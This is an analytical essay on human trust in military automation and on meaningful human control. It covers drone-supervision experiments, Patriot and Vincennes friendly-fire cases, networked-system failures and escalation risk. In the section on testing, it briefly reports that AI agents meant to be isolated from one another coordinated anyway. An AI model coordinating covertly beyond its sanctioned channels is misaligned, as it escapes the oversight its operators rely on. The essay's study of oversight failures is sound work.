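False alarms are hard to avoid when threats are rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, and one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile. Among 100,000 aircraft, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flags 999 others, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. Officers may correctly learn from experience that alarms are usually false, but they would still be wrong to ignore the next one if a missed attack could sink the ship.

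Kahn and colleagues give a military example of under-reliance. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The researchers say that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

People may also reject a machine's advice because the decision is a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, describes participants who questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some agreed with the robot's suggestion but gave their own reasons. These are written comments, though, and people may defer to a machine more than they admit.

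### When one of several machines is unreliable

When one machine fails, an operator who supervises several has to decide how much to trust the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver who loses trust only in the cruise control has component-specific trust, while one who also loses trust in the car's other automated aids has system-wide trust.

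In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants tended to treat the two aids as a single unit, and the less reliable aid lowered their trust in the better one. Later researchers call this the pull-down effect. Judging each aid separately takes attention, and the tracking task left participants little to spare.

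Later experiments told participants how accurate each aid was or gave them feedback on their answers. This helped them respond more accurately when every aid was perfect, but system-wide trust still dominated (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013). This summary comes from Shaw's *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (2022), a report on research for the US Air Force that studied the question with drones instead of gauges.

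Shaw had 161 students supervise four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets on their own, and software labelled each target as friendly or enemy. A student could accept the label without looking or check a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, all four drones' labels were always correct. For the rest, one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time, and the other three drones' labels were always correct. Half the students knew each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer.

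Students who had an unreliable drone but no accuracy figures trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally. Students who knew the figures gave the faulty drone lower trust ratings. But they identified targets only slightly better than the uninformed students, so the information improved their ratings much more than their performance.

An operator who trusts all machines equally when some are less reliable can check too little or too much. For the four drones, suppose that each check counts as a loss of 1 and always reveals a wrong label, and that acting on a wrong label counts as a loss of 10. Checking a label from the faulty drone prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while checking the others prevents none. An operator who treats every drone as 92.5% reliable, the group's true average, expects a check to prevent a loss of only 0.075 × 10 = 0.75. That is less than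 the loss from checking, so the operator checks nothing and misses the faulty drone's errors. If acting on a wrong label counts as a loss of 40 instead, the same operator expects each check to prevent a loss of 3 and checks everything, so three out of four checks are wasted.

System-wide trust can be reasonable, however. If four drones run the same software and one mislabels a lorry, the other three may well do the same. It was an error in Shaw's experiment only because he had made the other drones perfect, which an operator in the field could not know. Experience would eventually show which drones make mistakes, but this can take a long time when mistakes are rare. A drone that is right 70% of the time has only a 4% chance of getting nine labels right in a row, so a careful observer would soon notice that it is unreliable. A drone that is right 99% of the time has a 5% chance of getting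 300 right in a row, so during most missions an operator could not tell it from a perfect one.

The best-known test with military personnel found no pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that researchers from the US Air Force and two contractors put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones and chose one drone to attack an important ground target. In four of the missions, one drone made an error. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper) describes the error as falling behind in the formation before correcting itself.

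The pilots trusted the faulty drone less, but their trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. The faulty drone also took more mental effort to supervise. The researchers had expected pilots to separate drones of different types more easily, so in some missions the researchers named two drones "Snake" and two "Lion" and suggested that their abilities differed. The naming made no significant difference.

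The pilots and students had different information, so comparing them doesn't show whether experience makes people better at judging machines separately. The pilots could see a drone drop out of formation, and an air battle manager told them if they had not reported it within 20 seconds. This made them more like Shaw's informed students, who also rated the faulty drone separately. A fair test of experience would give pilots and students the same task, ideally with a less obvious error such as a wrong label.

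Thirteen pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Joseph Lyons, the Air Force scientist who led the study, told Dolan that it needs replication. Falling behind in formation for a moment is weak evidence of whether a drone can hit a target, and even weaker evidence of whether the other three can. A drone that attacked the wrong vehicle might have damaged trust in the whole group.

### Swarms that lose drones

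An operator cannot keep a separate level of trust for each drone in a swarm of 256, so they have to judge the group. The Air Force Research Laboratory and several partners have studied what happens when part of a swarm fails. In a 2020 experiment by August Capiola and colleagues, people watched recordings of simulated swarms searching for targets. They said they would be more willing to rely on a swarm in future when a smaller share of its drones failed.

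Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, let participants steer the swarm. They recruited 26 members of the public through online advertisements and word of mouth, paid them ten cents for each target the swarm found, and kept the 23 with complete data for the analysis. Each participant did six three-minute searches with 256 drones. One minute into a search, between 5% and 50% of the drones failed. The participant could then change the swarm's direction once, at any time, and the researchers treated a long wait before doing so as a sign of trust.

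| Share of drones that failed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trustworthiness rating (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| Average wait before steering (seconds) | 33 | 19 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 14 |

Both measures were lowest when half the swarm failed, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The pandemic had stopped the experiment early. The researchers calculated that with a group of 23, they could reliably detect only an effect that explained at least 5% of the variation, and the observed effects explained 3% or 4%. The result is therefore inconclusive and does not show that people ignore failures.

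It also doesn't show whether people notice failures on their own, because a panel on the screen displayed them. If drones failed without an alert, the operator would have to infer it from the swarm's movement, and earlier research suggests that people find swarms hard to interpret.

The participants' trust ratings had almost no relation to how long they waited before steering the swarm (correlation −0.01), so a designer could not have used the ratings to predict when operators would intervene. The wait may be a poor measure of trust, since someone can steer early because they distrust the swarm or because they have seen a promising direction.

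How much an operator's trust should fall depends on why the drones failed. If 13 of 256 hit trees, the other 243 can carry on almost as well as before, and the operator's trust should hardly change. If an enemy has begun to corrupt the software they all share, the operator has reason to stop trusting the rest. Hamdan and colleagues told participants only that the swarm might meet unexpected countermeasures, and they recommend varying the cause in future experiments. A display that gave the likely cause would help an operator more than one that only counted the losses.

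### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested large groups of ground robots and drones at US Army urban training sites. In the final exercise, one swarm commander supervised more than 100 vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied whether the work overloaded the commander.

*Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) reports that Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The commander did not drive the vehicles. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and the researchers also took physiological measurements in the final exercise. According to Oregon State University, where Adams is a professor, an algorithm used wearable sensors to estimate overall workload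 and seven of its components, including cognitive, visual and fine motor work.

In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commander's estimated workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult heat and wind. Earlier studies of ground robots had found that workload rose with the number of vehicles and often reduced performance, Adams told IEEE Spectrum.

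A few minutes of overload can matter a great deal, because a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 1.8 km in three minutes. Overload is also most likely when many things happen at once, which is when an operator most needs to notice a mistake. The physiological measurements are estimates from a model, so the threshold does not mark the exact point at which a commander stops coping.

The university's announcement, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can supervise that many robots. Whether this is right depends on what "supervise" means. If a commander divided an hour equally among 100 vehicles, each would get 36 seconds. That may be enough time to direct a group through plays, but not to check what each vehicle has decided. Completing a mission shows that the commander could direct the swarm, but to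 show that one person can also catch its errors, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many the commander finds.

### Training, explanations and displayed confidence

Training probably helps, but a little knowledge of AI may do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. If their background caused this, a short introductory course could make sceptical recruits more trusting without teaching them when to doubt. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether the background was the cause. An armed force could find out by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of its recruits and testing all of them afterwards.

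The content of training matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that reported more automation-bias errors when people used systems that were always highly accurate than when they used systems whose accuracy varied. A crew that has only seen its classifier succeed has had no practice noticing its failures. Instructors could provide that practice by inserting faults into exercises.

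Research that Kahn and colleagues summarise found that explanations from the software can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Getting people to verify the output for themselves worked better. An accurate explanation can also mislead. For example, a classifier might correctly report that it labelled a track hostile because of its speed, when the tracker had calculated the speed wrongly.

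Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the robot experiments gave an answer before the robot spoke, and they still changed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. Answering first probably helps only when people can check the evidence again, and these participants could not see the symbol again.

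Telling people that a system has been well tested affects some groups more than others. In the aircraft experiments, participants were told that the algorithm had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Among the 9,000 adults, the stronger description raised the rate of changing answers by only about 1.7 percentage points, and it mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than average. Kahn and colleagues found almost no effect among the younger people they compared with the cadets, but the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%).

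Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it matched the system's reliability more closely. Relying more on a well-tested system would be sensible in real life. In the experiment, though, the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, however they had described the system, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate. People who pay attention to a reliability label do better only if the label is true. The Air Force targeting program that vastly overestimated its own success rate would have most misled the cadets who paid attention to such labels.

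### What the experiments leave out

Combat data could answer some of these questions, but little of it is public. A log can record that a classifier labelled a vehicle hostile and that an officer agreed within four seconds. To judge whether the officer was right to agree, researchers would also need to know what the vehicle was, what else the officer could see, and whether there was time to check. The vehicle's identity is often unknown after a strike.

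The aircraft experiments took minutes, and each swarm search lasted three minutes. A watch officer may watch correct tracks for hours before one is wrong, and boredom could cause errors that a short test cannot reveal. The participants also knew that their mistakes would not kill anyone. In the experiments with aircraft, talking robots and Shaw's four drones, researchers set the machine's accuracy in advance. An AI model in real use may fail repeatedly on one kind of target and perform well on the rest, a pattern that an attentive operator could learn.

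Military operators also work in teams, so an officer who has not tested a classifier may trust it because an experienced colleague does. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) examines how trust in autonomous systems spreads between people, and compares friends with strangers. On a ship, rank would also matter, since a junior operator may be slow to question a display that the captain relies on.

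The most important omission in these experiments is sub-systems that depend on each other. The gauges and drones worked side by side, so one could fail without affecting the others. On a frigate, a tracking error carries through to the classifier and the threat ranking, so the operator should trust their results less, even though both are working perfectly. An experiment could give crews a hidden tracking error and test whether they stop relying on the ranking, and whether they rely on it again once someone fixes the tracker.

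## How does coordination between systems fail?

Systems that pass results to one another can destroy the wrong target even when most of their parts work as designed. The best-documented cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. Both times, the software wrongly identified a missile, and nobody had the information to correct the error in time.

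### Two Patriot shoot-downs

The Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, the batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft but could protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the profile that a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The profile was very broad because it covered missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at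 them.

The battery then sent the Tornado an identification signal and got no reply. The transponder had probably lost power, and because the cockpit gave no warning, the airmen didn't know to follow the procedure for aircraft that cannot identify themselves. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either.

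The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider air picture, which might have shown them that the track was friendly. They had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew fired on the Tornado and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

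Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second check before any further launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had led the Army's study of the human errors in both cases. By his account, radar interference created a false track, which the software labelled a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level wanted to prepare for an attack and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

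The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command gave a different account. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

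The accounts partly fit together, because Hawley says the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire. They disagree about whether the batteries had detected the jet at all. Central Command did not explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. A false track would explain the mistake. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the missile-defence critic Theodore Postol suggested that Patriot batteries had picked up signals from one another's radars and generated false targets. His conjecture fits Hawley's account. If it is right, each radar may have worked properly on its own, and the two batteries' agreement was poor evidence of a real missile.

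| | Tornado | F/A-18 (Hawley's account) |
|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | The missile profile was too broad, and the transponder failed without a cockpit warning | Interference created a false track, and the interceptor homed in on a passing jet |
| Crew | They fired on the software's label without waiting | The officer did not know, or forgot, that ready launchers would fire |
| Organisation | It deployed the battery without its communications equipment and trained crews to trust the system | It kept the automatic mode on and used standby as a safeguard |

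Even that software error began with a human decision, because people chose the broad profile. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley blames designers for automating every function they could and leaving operators to supervise the rest. He also finds automation bias among the crews, but traces it to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. An Army board wanted to reprimand the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight.

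The evidence supports putting most of the blame on the organisation, because it had several warnings. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Hawley had warned against relying on that mode in a 1992 paper. The identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

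Even rare errors were dangerous because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. The two shoot-downs of coalition aircraft amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American batteries.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent before it engages a track. Crews also learned how to question the system's labels. But Hawley reports that similar errors occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

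### Does a human decision prevent such errors?

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot, but the case of the cruiser Vincennes shows why that may not be enough. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew shot down an airliner, Iran Air 655, about seven minutes after it took off. The crew themselves classified the aircraft, judged it a threat and decided to fire.

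A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recordings. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Investigators thought the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The operator's equipment was apparently still checking that spot after the airliner had left.

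The display made the crew's task harder because it gave height as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. Some later analysts also suspect the data link. Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides had given the airliner different track numbers, and the network kept the one from Sides. They think the discarded number was then reassigned to a descending aircraft, so an officer who asked about the old number received that aircraft's height. If so, the data was correct, but the crew applied it to the wrong aircraft because the airliner's track number had changed.

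Montgomery criticises policy-makers for assuming that human judgement is better than a machine's, and the Vincennes case supports her criticism. A rule to trust the system's data would have protected the airliner, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trusted its system. Both crews needed a separate source of information and time to compare it with what they believed.

Sometimes a person gets the answer right. Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, later wrote that he had judged the airliner harmless, though this did not stop the launch. The errors that people prevent are also hard to count, because an officer who correctly holds fire rarely causes an inquiry. These cases are therefore evidence that human approval can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

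### Friendly fire since 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area.

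The Navy's investigation describes several gaps in the information available to Gettysburg's crew. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's identification equipment had intermittent faults, including a failure to match its replies with tracks from CEC, the Navy's shared radar network. The crew on duty did not know that the equipment wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

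The investigators still held the captain responsible, finding his decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also criticised the carrier group, whose watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have spared the second crew. The ship had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

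U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem involved software and affected other ships. Blaming only the crew would leave that fault in place, but even with the software repaired, crews would still need to learn to check whether their equipment works. As with the Tornado, people treated a missing friendly signal as evidence of an enemy when the equipment had failed.

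Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack. Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, and all six crew members ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles after the F-15s appeared on radar and Kuwaiti forces declared them hostile. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also cites sources who described it as Kuwaiti friendly fire. None of these accounts explains why the jets looked hostile, so the case is not evidence that software or a data link failed.

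### Failures without a broken part

A network can turn one weak observation into apparent certainty. Suppose ship A's system estimates a 20% chance that an aircraft is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 4. Its radar then records a manoeuvre that is three times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. Ship A sends the observation to ship B, which includes it in its own report and sends that report back.

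If A's software treats the report as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. Another round raises them to 27 to 4, or 87%, even though neither ship has seen anything new and neither radar has made an error. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each measurement with its origin so that software counts it only once. CEC avoids much of the problem because it shares individual measurements, but a network that sends finished conclusions can lose the record of where they came from. Corrections can be undone in a similar way. If A relabels the aircraft as friendly but a broken link keeps the change from reaching C, the old label can return to A when the link recovers, unless the software checks which label is newer.

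Feedback occurs when each system responds to the other's output. The biologist Michael Eisen described a harmless example in 2011, involving two booksellers on Amazon whose software set prices automatically. One seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

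in every round. A textbook about flies eventually cost more than $23 million. At that rate, a price of $100 would pass $20 million after 52 rounds.

Military radars can escalate their power in the same way. A radar might transmit more strongly when it detects interference. If a second radar follows the same rule, each would increase the interference at the other until both reached full power, making them easier for an enemy to find and perhaps no better at detecting targets. A power limit would stop the growth, as a maximum price would have done for the book, but the designers have to foresee the loop or set limits on everything.

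The makers of different systems may also attach different meanings to the same message. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster impulses in pound-force seconds while another team's expected newton-seconds. Checks can catch a mismatch in units, but a mismatch in meaning is harder to find. An aircraft engineer may take a silent transponder as a sign of a blown fuse, while someone writing rules for a missile battery may take it as a sign of an enemy. The order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was similarly ambiguous, because the officer meant "prepare" but the system, in automatic mode, fired.

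An enemy can exploit the connections between systems. A jammer can record a radar pulse and send back a copy ten microseconds after the real echo, which makes a target appear 1.5 km farther away. A single ship might detect the trick by comparing its radar with its camera. In a network, data on the false target can also reach ships that have no view of the area and cannot check it. A second radar in a different place would help if the software treats that radar's failure to detect anything there as evidence against the track.

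Forgers can also fake the data that ships broadcast about themselves. In June 2021, USNI News reported, public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. A person exposed the false positions by checking a source the forger didn't control. Software could make the same comparison, but it would need a source other than drones with the same classifier, because a painted pattern that fools one may fool them all.

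Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that such developments make it harder for users to understand what might trigger an attack. They explain that older automatic air-defence guns raised fewer concerns partly because they stayed in one place, near their users, and fired at simple kinds of target. But the Patriot battery in Kuwait also stayed in one place, near its crew, and was meant to fire at missiles. These conditions limit the harm, but they did not give the crew the information it lacked.

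### Why testing the parts does not test the whole

A tester who approves ten systems separately has tested none of the connections between them. Ten systems form

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs,

as well as 120 groups of three. Suppose there are also ten conditions that can each be on or off, such as jamming, rain or a failed data link. They can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so testing every pair of systems under all of them would take 46,080 tests. At ten tests a day, this would last more than 12 years, and a software update could make some of the results obsolete.

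Testers can efficiently find faults that appear when two things go wrong together, such as jamming during rain, by running all ten systems together and choosing conditions so that each test covers many combinations. Six well-chosen tests cover every combination of settings for each pair of the ten conditions, so testers do not need to try every combination of all ten.

The Tornado's loss required more than two contributory factors. The British inquiry listed eight, including the broad missile profile, the dead transponder, the missing communications and the crew's training. Five on-or-off conditions have 32 combinations, and six tests can cover at most six. Simulation allows many more tests, but only of interactions that its programmers included. If they modelled each Patriot radar separately, no number of runs would show one radar creating false targets for another.

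Testing for rare failures also requires very large samples. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion. If there were two million observations, two shoot-downs would be a failure rate of one in a million. Testers would need about three million error-free trials to show, with 95% confidence, that a system had a lower rate.

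Testers may not know which systems interact. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated. A test plan based only on the official connections would miss such contact.

Problems can also go unrepaired after they are found. Exercises had already exposed Patriot's identification problem. Hawley explains that the Pentagon often leaves serious testing until development is nearly complete, when a redesign would exceed the budget and delay the schedule. Testing the combined system earlier, with ordinary crews and faults they do not expect, would give developers time to act on the results.

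### Escalation between opposing forces

Opposing forces cannot test their systems together, since neither will show its software to the other. Suppose a Blue drone points its targeting radar at a Red drone to identify it. Red's software responds to targeting radar with jamming, and Blue's software treats jamming as an attack and fires at the jammer. A commander could defend each rule as a reasonable precaution, but together the rules turn an attempt at identification into an exchange of fire within seconds, although neither side intended to attack.

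Writers on autonomous weapons often compare this danger with the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. According to a report by two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Other researchers think the large sale contributed less to the crash, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

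The comparison shows how programs with limited aims can produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted. But the exchange automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and two navies have no outside body that could pause a fight between them. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

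In other ways, war is less prone to such a crash. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while drones must fly to their targets and carry few weapons. A missile that takes ten minutes to arrive gives commanders time to call each other, if they know what has happened and have a working line. The danger is greatest when forces are close together, as they often are in the South China Sea.

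*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future Asian crisis in which armed forces used autonomous systems widely. Players directed the United States, China and other countries. Some switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Setting a system to act faster may therefore be a poor way to threaten an opponent, because it leaves the opponent less time to back down.

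A wargame can reveal a plausible route to escalation, but not how likely it is. The designers had to invent the future weapons and decide how they would behave, and the players knew that nobody would die. Officers in a real crisis might be more cautious than the players, or have less time to think. Researchers could next run the same crisis many times, varying only the delay before the systems respond, and compare how often the players lose control of it.

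## Is human control still meaningful when systems coordinate among themselves?

People can still control an attack prepared by several systems if the person approving it can find out what the software left out, or if a commander has set limits beforehand that are narrow enough to rule out serious mistakes. If neither condition is met, the approval adds little control. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about which condition matters more and how often armed forces meet either one. Most discuss the question in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that a small British organisation introduced in 2013.

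### How the idea developed

*Killer Robots* (2013), by the non-governmental organisation Article 36, criticised British policy as ambiguous. A minister had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the defence ministry's doctrine said that it would be only a small technical step from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that such firing could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control means little unless it requires more than that.

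The organisation therefore asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator and planners must have information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

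The requirement to know why an object was suggested already covers intermediate decisions. An officer who sees only "hostile, priority 1" on a screen does not know the reason for the suggestion. A critic writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point objects that the information requirement adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather such information. That objection is fair for geography and weapon effects, but a commander could ask an analyst why they had picked a building and may not be able to get a reason from software.

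In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have real control. They argue that control improves when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, when users have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings, when people can act and intervene in time, and when someone is accountable for the outcome. They leave it to politics to decide how much of each is enough.

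Roff and Moyes argue that someone must exercise control at the tactical level, over each attack, so a general's order for a whole campaign would not count. A weapon could not go on from one attack to the next without a new human order. But they concede that nobody has defined how large a single attack may be. If 40 warheads spread over 15 acres make up one attack, a government could claim the same for a swarm that searches a valley all afternoon. They want the requirement of human control to prevent governments from stretching the term "attack" in this way.

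*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) instead draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may recognise a good reason to go outside and still be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. The paper extends the theory to processes that include machines, and derives two necessary conditions for control.

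They call the first "tracking", though "responsiveness" is a less confusing name because the term has nothing to do with radar tracks. The whole system, including its people, must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, if there were children at the target, the system would detect them and the attack would change. As an example of failure, they describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but someone noticed that it was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures.

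The other condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. This understanding can come well before the harm, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink.

Neither condition requires a person to press a button or act at a particular moment. Control becomes a feature of the whole arrangement of people and machines, so the account suits sub-systems well. However, control doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions, in which case the commander is guilty because they were in control.

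### Do chains of sub-systems meet the two conditions?

Suppose a drone films soldiers loading wounded men onto an army lorry, and the commander has forbidden attacks on vehicles carrying wounded. A classifier with two labels, "military lorry" and "civilian lorry", correctly labels it a military lorry. A second program ranks the lorry as a target, and a third pairs it with a weapon. The officer at the end of the chain sees a correct label, a correct position and a suitable weapon. Every program has met its specification, but the chain cannot respond to the commander's order because the classifier had no way to report that the lorry was carrying wounded.

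A chain therefore responds to a reason only if each sub-system preserves the facts that the reason depends on. Engineers could test this by feeding the chain two films that differ only in whether the men are wounded, and checking whether the recommendation changes. The classifier could score 100% on its maker's tests without the maker discovering the problem. Even a test of the full chain covers only the reasons that someone has thought of.

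People can supply what the software lacks. If the officer also sees the video, he or she may notice the stretchers and call off the attack. Whether the same software is under human control can therefore depend on whether a headquarters shows its officers the video or only the labels.

Tracing is harder to achieve in a chain of systems, because one engineer may understand the tracker and another the classifier without either knowing what happens when the two disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a system's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. The loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq came close to this, since Hawley understood the danger of Patriot's automatic mode but did not command the batteries, and by his account the officer in charge overlooked that danger.

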